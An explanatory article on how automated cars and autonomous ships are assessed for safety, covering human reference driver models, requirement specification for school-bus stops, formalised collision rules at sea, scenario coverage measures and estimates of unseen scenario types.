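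A *reference driver model* is a mathematical description of how a driver responds. Engineers run it through the same simulated event as the automated car, and if the model avoids a crash, the car should too. Some models represent a single driver and give a pass-or-fail result. Others represent a whole population, from cautious to aggressive drivers, and let engineers estimate how many crashes and injuries the car would prevent.

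A behaviour-based approach starts from how a careful driver is expected to behave, such as leaving a safe gap or slowing early for a hazard. The manufacturer turns these expectations into measurable requirements, then shows that the car meets them. It can do this for ordinary driving as well as emergencies.

### One braking scenario, judged both ways

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) on a motorway. A car ahead in the next lane, doing a steady 20 metres per second (45 mph), begins to move into the automated car's lane. The gap is closing at 10 metres per second.

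UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane-keeping systems, contains two reference models for this kind of event. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes both. In the simpler one, the simulated driver notices the other car when it strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, an emergency stop.

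At these speeds, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds between the modelled driver noticing the other car and starting to brake. It shrinks by another 9.5 metres while the driver slows to match the other car's speed, so the driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a crash. If the gap is 25 metres, the modelled driver avoids the crash with about 4 metres to spare, so the automated car must avoid it too. If the gap is 18 metres, the modelled driver crashes, and the regulation's guidance would class the collision as one that a careful human could not have prevented.

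Now suppose the manufacturer uses a behaviour-based approach and sets two expectations. The car should begin braking within half a second of the other car's drift, and it should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared when that is enough to avoid a crash, because a sudden stop endangers whoever is behind. With a 25-metre gap, a car that met both expectations would stay about 6 metres clear. A car that copied the reference model would also avoid the crash, but it would meet neither expectation, because it would brake late and then harder than a prompt driver would need to.

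With an 18-metre gap, a collision is excusable under the reference model but not under the behavioural expectation, because a car that braked fully after half a second would have avoided the other by about 3.5 metres. An assessor could also ask why the car was passing slower traffic at such a speed. The reference model does not cover that question, since it only reacts by braking.

The behaviour-based approach is stricter here only because of the half-second limit, which is invented for this example. A manufacturer that allowed itself a second and a half would face an easier test than the reference model's. How strict the test is therefore depends largely on whether the authority accepts the manufacturer's explanation of its figures.

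The reference models' figures can also be challenged. Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another car had cut in and the human driver had braked in time. The researchers simulated each event without the human's braking and let each model respond instead. The simpler model reacted in 34 events. It braked later than the human in 27 of those, and its median delay overall was half a second. It crashed in three events. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

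The other model, which predicts the paths of nearby cars, did not crash in any of the events. It braked earlier than the human in 28 events, by a median of 0.7 seconds, and once braked for a car two lanes away. A benchmark that brakes this readily could class some crashes as preventable when no careful human would have prevented them.

The comparison favours the human drivers because the researchers chose events that people had survived, but crashes made up under half a percent of the original collection, so the effect is probably small. The drivers were also younger than average, and the researchers doubt that they were especially careful, so a model of a careful driver ought to do at least as well as these drivers did.

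In the motorway example, if the simpler model reacted half a second sooner, the dividing line would move from 21 metres to 16, and a manufacturer would have to prevent crashes that it doesn't have to prevent under the present model. The researchers traced the three crashes to cars that moved sideways quickly. The model's reaction time is fixed, while people tend to react faster when a situation is more urgent.

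Existing reference models also cover only simple encounters with one to three road users, according to *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which proposes learning a model from a large collection of human driving instead. Such a model might handle a busier scene, such as children boarding a school bus while other cars drive past. But the data would have to come from careful drivers, and someone would still have to decide which drivers count as careful.

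### What an average can hide

In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. An automated fleet replaces them and kills 70 a year, 30 in vehicles and 40 on foot. The fleet kills 30% fewer people overall but twice as many pedestrians, many of whom never chose to use it.

Rare catastrophes are harder to spot. Suppose that the fleet kills 50 people in a normal year, but once a decade a fault in its shared software causes a disaster that kills another 200. The long-run average is again 70 deaths a year. In most years, though, the death toll is 50, and a regulator could easily conclude that the fleet is half as dangerous as human drivers.

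Some dangerous behaviour doesn't appear in casualty figures. When the Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus with its stop arms out, nobody was hurt, so the extra distance, if anything, lowered the company's casualty rate per mile.

Philip Koopman, an American engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, has raised this objection for years. NCC Group repeats the argument that a car could be safer overall while making catastrophic mistakes that no competent human would make, and adds that companies can choose the figures that suit them. When the British government consulted on its safety principles, the firm advised against using human drivers as the main benchmark. Koopman and the lawyer William Widen have also argued that safety should mean more than a reduction in net harm. Nolte and colleagues agree that harm can include breaking the law, but reply that established definitions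 of risk already allow for this, so the two sides disagree more about terminology than about whether passing the school bus should count.

Defenders of averages can reasonably reply that an average still measures lives saved. In the imaginary city, 30 people a year survive who would otherwise have died. A regulator who rejected the fleet because of the pedestrian deaths would be choosing more deaths overall, and the extra deaths would matter just as much even though the victims would be hard to identify. Delaying a machine that is already safer than the average driver until it matches a careful one would also lead to more deaths.

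This is a strong argument against requiring a machine to do better on every measure before anyone may use it, but a weaker one for looking only at the average. The developer might be able to save the pedestrians as well as the passengers by improving how the cars detect people on foot. The argument also depends on knowing the average, which is only a forecast before release, and few companies have driven as many miles as Waymo.

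A regulator can keep a criterion for average risk and add more specific limits. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" criteria, which apply to the overall risk, from "scenario-based" criteria for particular kinds of event. A limit on pedestrian deaths would have revealed the problem in the imaginary city. However, pedestrians were only a fifth of the original deaths, so measuring their death rate as precisely as the total would take about five times as much driving. Casualties involving school buses are so rare that a developer can't usefully wait for them, so it is more practical to test whether the vehicle follows a rule about when to stop.

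## Specifying where the machine may operate and how it must behave

Someone must write down where a car may drive, which decisions it will make there and which choices are acceptable before anyone can check whether it follows a rule about school buses. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, the York group's manual (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), gives developers a method for doing this. The developer describes the operating domain, breaks the machine's work there into decisions, identifies how each decision could cause harm, and turns the findings into safety requirements. The method assumes the acceptance criterion has already been set. Developers usually have to repeat the steps because a late discovery, such as a camera that works badly in low sunlight, can change the operating domain.

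### Describing the operating domain

The right level of detail for a description of the operating domain is hard to judge. If an office robot's description lists "walls", it also has to give their material, because some sensors can't detect translucent walls. The description for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for adults and children. For a car in Texas, "two-way road" is too coarse, because the duty to stop for an oncoming school bus depends on whether the two directions share a roadway.

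HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which the engineering firm and its partners wrote for Britain's Department for Transport, also distinguishes the domain the designers had in mind from the "target operating domain", the actual streets where the vehicle will run. An inspector can't learn from a generic description that one bus stop on the route is just past a blind bend. The firm would not let a developer test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then carry passengers in Milton Keynes. Being limited to a named route is a modest restriction for the low-speed shuttles that the report mainly covers, but it would be a much heavier one for a company that wants to cover whole cities.

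### Finding the decisions that could cause harm

The developer next splits each scenario into steps, marking where the machine needs to know something and where it has to choose. Each choice then goes into a table alongside the real state of the world and what the machine believes about it. For a car that has stopped opposite a school bus, part of the table might look like this:

| Bus's warning signal | Car's belief | Decision | Outcome |
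|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Stay stopped | Safe |
| On | On | Drive on | Hazardous: could hit a child |
| On | Off | Drive on | Hazardous: could hit a child |
| Off | On | Stay stopped | Obstructs traffic; a following driver could run into the car |
| Off | Off | Drive on | Safe if no child is still in the road |

The second row matches the fault in Waymo's recalled software, and the third matches the Austin incident as the preliminary account describes it. SACE would record both as the same hazardous scenario, in which the car is waiting opposite a stopped school bus whose signal is on, and then drives on. The scenario leaves out the car's belief because that is only a possible cause. The developer therefore has to prevent the car from driving on whatever the cause, which better cameras alone won't achieve.

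These tables grow quickly. One yes-or-no fact, two possible beliefs about it and two decisions give eight combinations. Adding whether a child is in the road raises the total to 32, and adding whether the roadway is divided raises it to 128. Hawkins and colleagues warn that too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable and too little hides important differences. They offer no formula for the right amount, so they rely on independent reviewers and simulation to find what the developer left out.

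Another method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for hazards in the interactions between parts of a system. Barker and colleagues say that it often lacks a way to convert its findings into requirements that engineers can verify. SACE makes the conversion easier because each hazardous scenario includes a decision, and forbidding that decision gives a first draft of the requirement, for example "the car shall not drive on while the signal is on".

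### From a legal duty to measurable behaviour

A first draft still leaves a tester with nothing to measure. SACE recommends sentence templates that make the writer state when a requirement applies: "while" introduces a continuing state, "when" a triggering event, and "if" something unwanted, such as a fault. At this stage the requirements should describe what the whole machine visibly does and leave its components for later. Applied to the Texas law, with illustrative figures, the templates might produce the following:

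| Question | Legal duty | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| When must the car stop? | When it approaches a stopped school bus, from either direction, that is showing its warning signal | When a stopped school bus on the same roadway shows its signal, the car shall begin braking within 0.5 seconds |
| At what distance? | Before reaching the bus | The car shall stop at least 10 metres from the bus, braking no harder than 3 metres per second squared |
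| For how long? | No time limit | While the signal is on, the car shall stay still, even if it is obstructing traffic |
| What ends the duty? | The bus moves off, its driver signals the car through, or the signal stops | The car shall stay still until the bus has moved 2 metres or its lights have been dark for 2 seconds in clear view, and nobody is in the car's path |
| What if the car can't see the signal? | Not stated | If something blocks the car's view of the signal, the car shall treat the signal as still on |

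The lights must stay dark for two seconds because they flash, and a single camera image of an unlit lamp can't show that they have stopped. The requirement about the car's path goes beyond the school-bus law, since a child may still be crossing when the lights go off. The table also leaves out the bus driver's signal. The law allows a driver to go when waved through but doesn't require it, so a developer who doubts that the software can recognise a wave may have the car keep waiting, which will sometimes take longer than it would with a human driver.

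A remote assistant's answer is only evidence about whether the signal has stopped. The signal stopping is one of the events that end the duty, but the assistant's answer is not. HORIBA MIRA recommends that a vehicle stay safe even if wireless data is lost or corrupted, and urges caution about letting remote inputs control its motion directly. A developer could follow that advice by requiring the car to stay stopped whenever the assistant's answer contradicts what the car's cameras show.

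The requirements for the whole car then determine what its parts must do. At 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, the car travels about 8 metres in the half-second before it brakes. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another 41 metres (speed² ÷ (2 × braking)). With the 10-metre gap, the cameras must recognise the signal from about 59 metres away. At 50 mph, the distance rises to 104 metres. If the cameras are reliable only up to 80 metres, the developer can fit better ones, allow harder braking, or revise the operating domain to limit the car to about 42 mph on roads where school buses stop.

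Vague wording slips easily into requirements, even in SACE, which calls for them to be clear and unambiguous. One of its sample requirements is that the alarms on an insulin pump shall not "unnecessarily distract or disturb" nurses. A tester couldn't apply that without knowing how many alarms are too many and which ones are necessary.

### From a sentence to one test

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, usually called functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a plain-language sentence that a non-engineer, such as a lawyer or a bus driver, could check. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and a range of values for each. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that someone can run it.

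| Level | School-bus example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car approaches a stopped school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road, while other vehicles pass the bus |
| Logical | Car's speed 20 to 45 mph; distance to the bus when the signal starts 10 to 150 metres; vehicles passing 0 to 5; signal lasts 10 to 120 seconds; view blocked for 0 to 10 seconds |
| Concrete | Car at 35 mph; signal starts at 80 metres; three vehicles pass; signal lasts 40 seconds; a van blocks the view for 3 seconds |

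In the concrete test, the car has 80 metres to stop and needs 59, so a failure to stop can't be blamed on lack of distance. The car passes if it stops at least 10 metres from the bus and stays there while the van blocks its view and until the lights have been off for two seconds. It fails if it assumes the signal has ended when the van is only hiding it.

Each level helps catch a different kind of mistake. Someone who knows school buses can point out, without reading any numbers, that the sentence omits children who cross behind the bus. An engineer can see from the ranges that nobody has considered a car doing 55 mph. The concrete test finds faults in the software, but only at the values chosen. Ten values for each of the five parameters would give 100,000 tests, so the developer needs a way to choose among them and to measure what the chosen tests cover.

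### What a list of competencies misses

Developers and regulators also use lists of *behavioural competencies*, the things a vehicle must be able to do, such as yielding to pedestrians or stopping for a school bus. HORIBA MIRA wants every system's definition to include such a list, along with a list of the minimum equipment that must be free of faults for the vehicle to operate in a given mode. A vehicle may have several combinations of competencies and required equipment. For example, if a long-range sensor isn't working, the vehicle might keep all its competencies but use them only at low speed.

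A list is easy to read and makes gross omissions obvious. But an item such as "responds to school buses" doesn't specify how well or in what conditions, and behaviours that work separately can fail when combined. Waymo's recalled software had this problem when it had to both stop for a school bus and keep out of its way.

A list of what a machine can do also does not cover what else it might do. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a design can satisfy every safety requirement and still be capable of something hazardous. They look for such behaviour by applying prompt words to each part of the design. Given the prompt "part of", an engineer might ask what happens if the car detects a bus but misses its stop arm. They suggest adding the prompt "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems, which would lead the engineer to consider a remote assistant who confidently gives the wrong answer.

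### Rules that rely on good seamanship

The rules for ships give engineers much less to work from than the Texas law, which specifies definite events. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, require a vessel to give way in some encounters and to "stand on", or hold its course and speed, in others. Rule 8, as quoted in *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), requires action to avoid collision to be "made in ample time and with due regard to the observance of good seamanship". Rule 2 refers to the ordinary practice of seamen. Neither rule gives a number, because the drafters trusted trained officers to judge each case. Officers don't always justify that trust. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 collisions that found breaches of the rules were the largest contributing factor.

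In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues at DNV, which certifies ships, translated eight of the rules into formulas that a computer can check against a simulated voyage. Each formula gives a score between −1 and 1. A positive score means the ship met the requirement, and a higher score means it did so by a wider margin.

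Rule 17 is an example of this translation. A stand-on vessel must at first hold its course, may take action once the other vessel is clearly failing to give way, and must act when the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision on its own. The DNV team suggests measuring the time left before the ships would meet. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre when seven minutes are left and must do so by five minutes, and the time left should never fall below two minutes. For ships closing at 20 knots, those times equal distances of about 2.3, 1.7 and 0.7 nautical miles. The team gives these limits as examples, to be adjusted for the ship and the location. Its final formula checks only the seven- and two-minute limits, so a ship that did nothing until three minutes before a collision could pass the check by turning just in time, despite missing the five-minute deadline.

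Formulas like these can impose conflicting requirements when a third ship is involved. In the team's demonstration, a ship should turn to starboard for a second ship approaching head-on but must hold its course for a third crossing from its port side. *Staying on Spec* (2026) explains that the regulations define these encounters for pairs of vessels and leave encounters among more vessels to seamanship.

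Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov, in *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation*, tried to measure seamanship, which they took to mean reducing the risk of collision for everyone and acting early. Their method draws around each ship an ellipse that others should keep out of, and predicts how badly the ships will intrude on each other's ellipses if they all hold course and speed. It multiplies that risk by a second figure, which rises as another ship comes deeper into a larger zone where a careful officer would already be manoeuvring. The product is high only when there is a risk of collision and the ship is late to respond.

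The method then combines the risks from all the other ships and produces a score for the whole encounter:

score = M × [1 + 0.75 × (2C − 1) × (1 − M)]

M is 1 minus the highest risk reached, and C is 1 minus the average risk divided by that peak. A ship therefore scores best if it keeps the peak low, and a brief peak lowers its score less than a long one.

The researchers tested the score on three ships heading for the same point at 20 knots, from directions 120 degrees apart. Under the rules, each ship has to give way to the one on its right and keep its course and speed for the one on its left. Experienced sailors would treat this as a roundabout, with every ship turning right. Simulated ships that did this early scored 0.99. Ships steered by planning software that applied the rules to each pair of ships hesitated, repeatedly changed speed and heading, and scored 0.78. They averaged 0.69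 over 100 variations in speed and course.

The score ranked the two performances as a sailor would, but it can't yet serve as a requirement. It has no pass mark, and the researchers set the size of the larger zone arbitrarily. The formula is also lenient about brief danger. The planner's peak risk was 0.38, which gives an M of 0.62, but the formula raised that to 0.78 because the danger passed quickly. One check would be to have examiners mark the same runs, as Project Bluebird's instructors did for air traffic control. *Good seamanship score quantification* develops the scoring method using recorded traffic in Danish waters. It adds the risk of running aground and allows for the possibility that a navigator may have had no risk-free option.

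Thomas Porathe of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology questions whether the rules need numbers at all. He argues in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019) that an autonomous ship's behaviour has to make sense to people on other vessels. A crew can see an early, obvious turn but not a crewless ship's seven-minute threshold, so a specification should include how a manoeuvre looks from another bridge as well as how much distance it leaves.

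### Common errors

Developers often make the mistake of defining a domain whose edge the machine can't recognise. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. Rain can turn to sleet and then to snow, which leaves the robot no clear point at which to stop. Developers can instead base the limit on something the machine can measure. A car's rainfall limit might be the point at which its fast windscreen wipers switch on, provided that this happens in lighter rain than the true limit. Developers can also leave a margin, such as a 12 km/h limit for a drone cleared for winds of 15 km/h. The machine may also need to wait before resuming, or it will switch in and out of autonomous operation with every gust.

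Even a machine that recognises the boundary may cross it without warning, so SACE requires a strategy for minimising risk while the machine is outside it. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car in weather beyond its limits may have to find a safe place to stop. Handing control to a person is another option, though the manual cites evidence that a driver can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. The developer must also analyse how the machine returns inside the boundary, and make sure that it never starts driving itself while still outside. Separate evidence is needed to show that the machine's departure can be detected during operation.

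Missing conditions are harder to notice because the requirement seems complete without them. The school-bus table requires the car to stop 10 metres short of the bus with gentle braking, but doesn't cover a signal that comes on when the car is already close. At 35 mph, even an emergency stop at 7 metres per second squared takes about 25 metres, including the half-second delay. If the signal starts when the car is 20 metres away, the car can't stop before reaching the bus. American school buses generally flash amber lights before the red ones, so the developer could require the car to slow to 15 mph on amber. At that speed, it could stop in under 7 metres. The logical scenario reveals the gap because it includes signals that start when the car is as little as 10 metres away.

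Requirements can also conflict, and the usual remedy is to rank them. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) puts emergency action first, giving way second and standing on last. Krasowski and Althoff limited their system to two vessels because the regulations don't specify how to resolve conflicts among more. The regulations also don't define "minimising risk" in an emergency, so Krasowski and Althoff couldn't write a formal requirement for it and programmed a set of emergency manoeuvres instead. In simulation, their vessel never collided and always obeyed the formalised rules.

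Pedersen and colleagues object that the ranking may break the law. Rule 13 requires an overtaking ship to keep clear until it is well past, even if its changing position makes it look like a crossing ship. With standing on ranked last, the software could instead tell the ship being overtaken to give way, so complying with the formal version of the rules does not guarantee complying with the law.

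The school-bus requirements need a ranking too. Under them, the car must stay still even if it is obstructing traffic, and an ambulance could be waiting behind it. The developer has to decide whether the car may pull aside without passing the bus, and how far it may move with children nearby.

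## Building a set of scenarios and measuring what it covers

A driverless car will meet many different situations, so its developer needs a large set of scenarios and a way to tell what the set leaves out. *Scenario coverage* measures how much of the operating domain the set represents. Engineers calculate it in several ways, and the same set can score 100% on one measure and very low on another.

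### Where scenarios come from

Experts can work out scenarios from the requirements, the traffic rules and a hazard analysis. These can include events that nobody has recorded, but the experts may overlook the same things as the designers. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) imagine a courier robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, having calculated that it can stop on the grass before it reaches some children. The designers never considered snow, which now covers the grass, so the robot keeps sliding. A tester who had also overlooked snow would not have included it in the scenarios and would have passed the robot.

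Crash records contain real dangerous events, but they mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers. They are unlikely to include software faults like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall. They also omit dangerous events that didn't end in a crash, such as the Austin incident.

Recordings of ordinary driving show how often different situations occur, but most driving is uneventful, and the recordings cover only the places and weather in which somebody drove. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) analysed drone footage of more than 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways. The footage contained 102,308 examples of following a vehicle at a steady speed, but only 819 of merging into an occupied lane. A developer could collect such motorway footage for years without recording a school bus loading children.

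A recorded drive can also be a poor test. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a gap between two cars in the next lane. One version of the software moves into the gap and gets too close to one of the cars, which reveals a fault. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the same recording no longer tests lane changes. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt later argued that reusing recorded drives is generally equivalent to testing at random, and that each new system needs new tests.

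A computer can generate thousands of scenarios, including ones that have never happened. Their bias comes from the ranges and instructions that developers give the computer. If it draws values at random, it will seldom produce the rare combinations that cause problems. If it searches for problems, it may keep finding the same kind, and some of its scenarios may be impossible in real traffic.

### Edge cases written by language models

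*Edge cases* are rare situations at the limits of the operating domain. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, University of York, 2026) used two language models on a laptop to write edge cases. The machine under test was a simulated robot in a circular room. It had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles around the wall in the right order while avoiding obstacles, which it detected with seven laser beams.

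The first model reads descriptions of the room, the robot and the requirements, and writes four layouts at a time. The second model criticises each layout, and the first revises it. The researchers noticed confirmation bias when a single model did both jobs. The robot then attempts each layout 50 times. If it succeeds 45 times or fewer, collides more than 24 times or reaches less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the first model writes variations on that layout. Otherwise, the first model is given a summary of recent layouts and writes something different.

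Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed 82% of its runs in one random set and about 80% in the other, which had more obstacles. It completed fewer runs in the models' layouts and collided more often. Two of the three worst layouts had obstacles packed around the robot's starting point, and in one of them it collided 144 times in 50 runs. The researchers also found that the robot can't detect when it is boxed in, and keeps trying until time runs out or it shoves an obstacle aside. Engineers can use findings like these to retrain the robot or add a safeguard.

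It is less clear how much the models' arrangement of the rooms contributed. They usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most allowed, while the random sets used varying numbers. A fairer comparison would have placed 10 obstacles and 20 tiles at random. The number of tiles may also explain why the robot typically earned higher rewards on the models' layouts, which puzzled the researchers. The robot gets a point for each correct tile, so a room with 20 tiles offers more points.

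The models' layouts also covered less of the room than randomly generated ones. The models often produced tidy patterns such as circles and blocking lines, and tended to place obstacles along the eight main compass directions. Some layouts had more than 10 obstacles, despite explicit instructions not to exceed that number. The obstacles never move, so the experiment provides little evidence about traffic. The method also has no absolute measure of coverage. Hodge and colleagues recommend using it alongside random generation.

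### Requirements, ranges and combinations

Coverage measures help engineers choose tests and decide when to stop testing, as *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) explains. A useful measure needs a maximum that testers can reach, and the number of miles driven has none.

*Requirements coverage* is the share of the stated requirements that the tests exercise. An inspector can check it easily, but it can't reveal a missing requirement. Tests could have covered 100% of the first version of the school-bus requirements, even though that version omitted the case where the signal starts when the car is too close to stop. Code coverage, the share of the software that runs during testing, has a similar weakness. If the courier robot has no code for snow, testing every line will not reveal the omission.

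To measure *parameter coverage*, testers divide each parameter's range into bands and count how many contain a test. For example, they could divide car speeds from 20 to 45 mph into five bands of 5 mph. A test at 41 mph would cover the top band but miss a fault that appears only above 42 mph. Standards call for good coverage of the operating domain but leave the choice of bands to industry-specific standards or expert judgement, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

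*Combination coverage* measures which combinations of values the tests have tried. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, one or two parameters cause most software failures, and nearly all failures involve six or fewer. Many developers therefore use *pairwise testing*, which tries every pair of values at least once.

Suppose a developer describes the school-bus encounter with eight parameters. These include the five in the logical scenario, such as the number of passing vehicles and how long something blocks the view. The other three are the light, the rain and the remote assistant's answer. If each parameter has five values, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, full combinations.

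There are far fewer pairs. Eight parameters make 28 pairs of parameters (8 × 7 ÷ 2), each with 25 pairs of values, for a total of 700. Each test includes 28 of these. If no pair appeared twice, 25 tests would be enough, but with eight parameters some repetition is unavoidable. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) puts the smallest possible set at between 29 and 33 tests. The table uses the paper's ranges for pairs, triples and fours.

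| Values tested together | Combinations to cover | Smallest set of tests | Share that 33 pairwise tests can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 700 | 29 to 33 | All |
| Triples | 7,000 | 145 to 185 | At most 26% |
| Fours | 43,750 | 675 to 1,245 | At most 5% |
| All eight | 390,625 | 390,625 | Less than 0.01% |

Suppose that the car wrongly drives on only when three vehicles pass the bus, a van blocks the view for ten seconds *and* the remote assistant says that the signal is off. The pairwise tests include every pair of these conditions, but the car passes any test that lacks the third. The three parameters have 125 combinations of values, and 33 tests can include at most 33 of them, so the developer has at best about a one-in-four chance of finding the fault. If the fault also needed heavy rain, the chance would fall to about one in twenty.

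Pairwise testing is more likely to find a fault that occurs over a wider range of parameter values. If two of the five values of each parameter could trigger the fault, eight of the 125 combinations would fail, and a set of 33 tests would include about two of them on average.

A developer who can run thousands of simulations has little reason to stop at pairs, since 1,245 tests would cover every combination of four values. Even that may not be enough for a driving system. The evidence that failures involve only a few factors comes largely from conventional software, such as databases, web servers and medical devices. In one NASA database application, combinations of at most two values accounted for 93% of failures, and combinations of at most three for 98%. A learned perception system responds to the whole scene, so a fault could depend on many more details. Testing all 390,625 combinations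 would still miss a fault that appeared only at a speed between two of the chosen ones, or one that depended on something nobody had listed, such as the bus's amber lights.

### Situations that actually arise

A scripted scenario doesn't always produce the situation its writer intended, because the machine's own choices affect what happens next. Alexander and colleagues proposed *situation coverage*, which measures the range of situations in which testers have tried the machine. They distinguish two scales. At the large scale, a tester could count parked cars as covered if the map shows one in the robot's lane. At the small scale, the tester watches the run and counts "overtakes a parked car" only if the robot does so.

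The small scale is more informative but harder to plan for. A developer might write a scenario in which three vehicles pass a school bus while the automated car waits opposite. If the car brakes early and arrives after the vehicles have gone, the test has covered a school bus but not the pressure of other traffic passing the bus.

Any measure that counts groups of situations relies on what Alexander and colleagues call a *uniformity hypothesis*, the assumption that the machine will behave, or at least fail, in the same way throughout each group. A group for "school bus with its signal on" might include both a clear morning and low sun behind the lights. After one success on the clear morning, developers would count the whole group as covered and could miss a failure in the glare. They therefore need a reason for grouping situations as they do, such as a record of what has confused similar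 machines. They can also plant faults in the software and see whether tests chosen using the measure find them.

A computer that generates tests only to raise the coverage figure may produce a set of easy tests that each add just one item to the list. Alexander and colleagues therefore advise against relying on situation coverage alone. They compare it to the code-coverage measure in the main standard for aircraft software. They call the rationale for that measure "extremely flimsy" but accept the measure as one part of a broader safety effort.

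### Coverage of recorded driving

A developer using recorded data needs to know whether the scenarios cover the operating domain and whether they account for everything in the recordings. To measure coverage of the operating domain, de Gelder and colleagues attach tags to each scenario, such as "truck" or "vehicle changing lane to the right". They set a target number of examples for each tag in each scenario category, calculate the percentage of each target that the data meets, and average the percentages. With a target of 100, for example, a tag with 12 examples in a category scores 12%. The German motorway data scored 100% for 18 tags and 10 categories when the target was 10 examples, but the score fell as the target rose.

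For the second question, they calculated that about 75% of the recorded time fell within at least one scenario. In the remaining time, either no other vehicle was nearby or none matched any of the ten categories. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would have raised the figure to 100% without any new recordings. The researchers warn that very broad categories, such as "driving on a motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also give 100% while missing important details. They suggest also measuring whether the scenarios account for each nearby vehicle, and for how long.

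All of this depends on finding the scenarios in the data. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) reports that a person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label one short scene. The researchers, from Stanford University and the autonomous-vehicle company Nuro, built a small model that labels one in about seven seconds.

To train SCOUT, researchers started with 90,000 scenes from a working fleet, each lasting 5 to 15 seconds. They labelled 10,000 of them with 68 types of conflict from an American study of everyday driving, such as one vehicle turning across another's path. They used 8,000 of the labelled scenes to adapt Gemma 3, a general model that handles images and text, and then used it to label the 80,000 unlabelled scenes. They trained SCOUT to predict Gemma's labels from data that the car's perception software already produces, so SCOUT doesn't need to process the video again.

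The researchers tested both models on the 2,000 labelled scenes they had held back. SCOUT's F1 score was 0.80 and Gemma's was 0.84. An F1 score combines precision, the share of reported conflicts that are correct, with recall, the share of actual conflicts that the model reports. SCOUT's precision was 0.82 and its recall was 0.79. Its recall was lowest, at 0.72, for conflicts involving turning vehicles.

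A developer could use SCOUT to search a large archive for common conflicts, but it is less reliable for checking whether the archive contains a rare one. Nearly one in five of its reports is wrong on average, so a conflict could appear covered when the fleet had never encountered it. A person would need to check the few scenes reported for each rare conflict. SCOUT also can't report a conflict that isn't on its list.

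The score should be read with caution because a largely automated program produced the reference labels, which Yildiz and colleagues treat as human. The test therefore mostly measures agreement between machines. Two of the results for Gemma are also hard to reconcile. Its labels matched the reference exactly in 76.2% of scenes, but it agreed on only 84.5% of individual labels. Both can be true only if, on average, it got about two-thirds of the labels wrong in the scenes where it made any mistake.

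### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can also use recorded encounters to estimate how much is missing from them. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with coloured balls in an urn. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The problem is to estimate the chance that the next ball will be a colour that has not yet appeared.

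The estimate uses the colours that have appeared exactly once. For driving, let N be the number of encounters and n₁ the number of scenario types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ n₁ ÷ N

If 40 types have appeared exactly once in 10,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. For a fleet that has 1,000 encounters a day, the expected number of encounters of new types the next day is about four.

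This works because 40 of the 10,000 encounters are the only ones of their type in the record, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. The next encounter should be about as likely to be new as one picked at random from the record, which gives a chance of about 40 in 10,000.

The estimated 0.4% of encounters still missing must consist of many rare types, because a single type that common would probably have appeared about 40 times by now. The developer therefore can't eliminate the missing 0.4% by adding one forgotten scenario.

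*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of this estimate at about 0.61 ÷ N. With 10,000 encounters, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate itself. But the worst case assumes the least favourable mix of types. The error here is probably closer to 0.1 percentage points, because a count of 40 normally varies by six or seven through chance.

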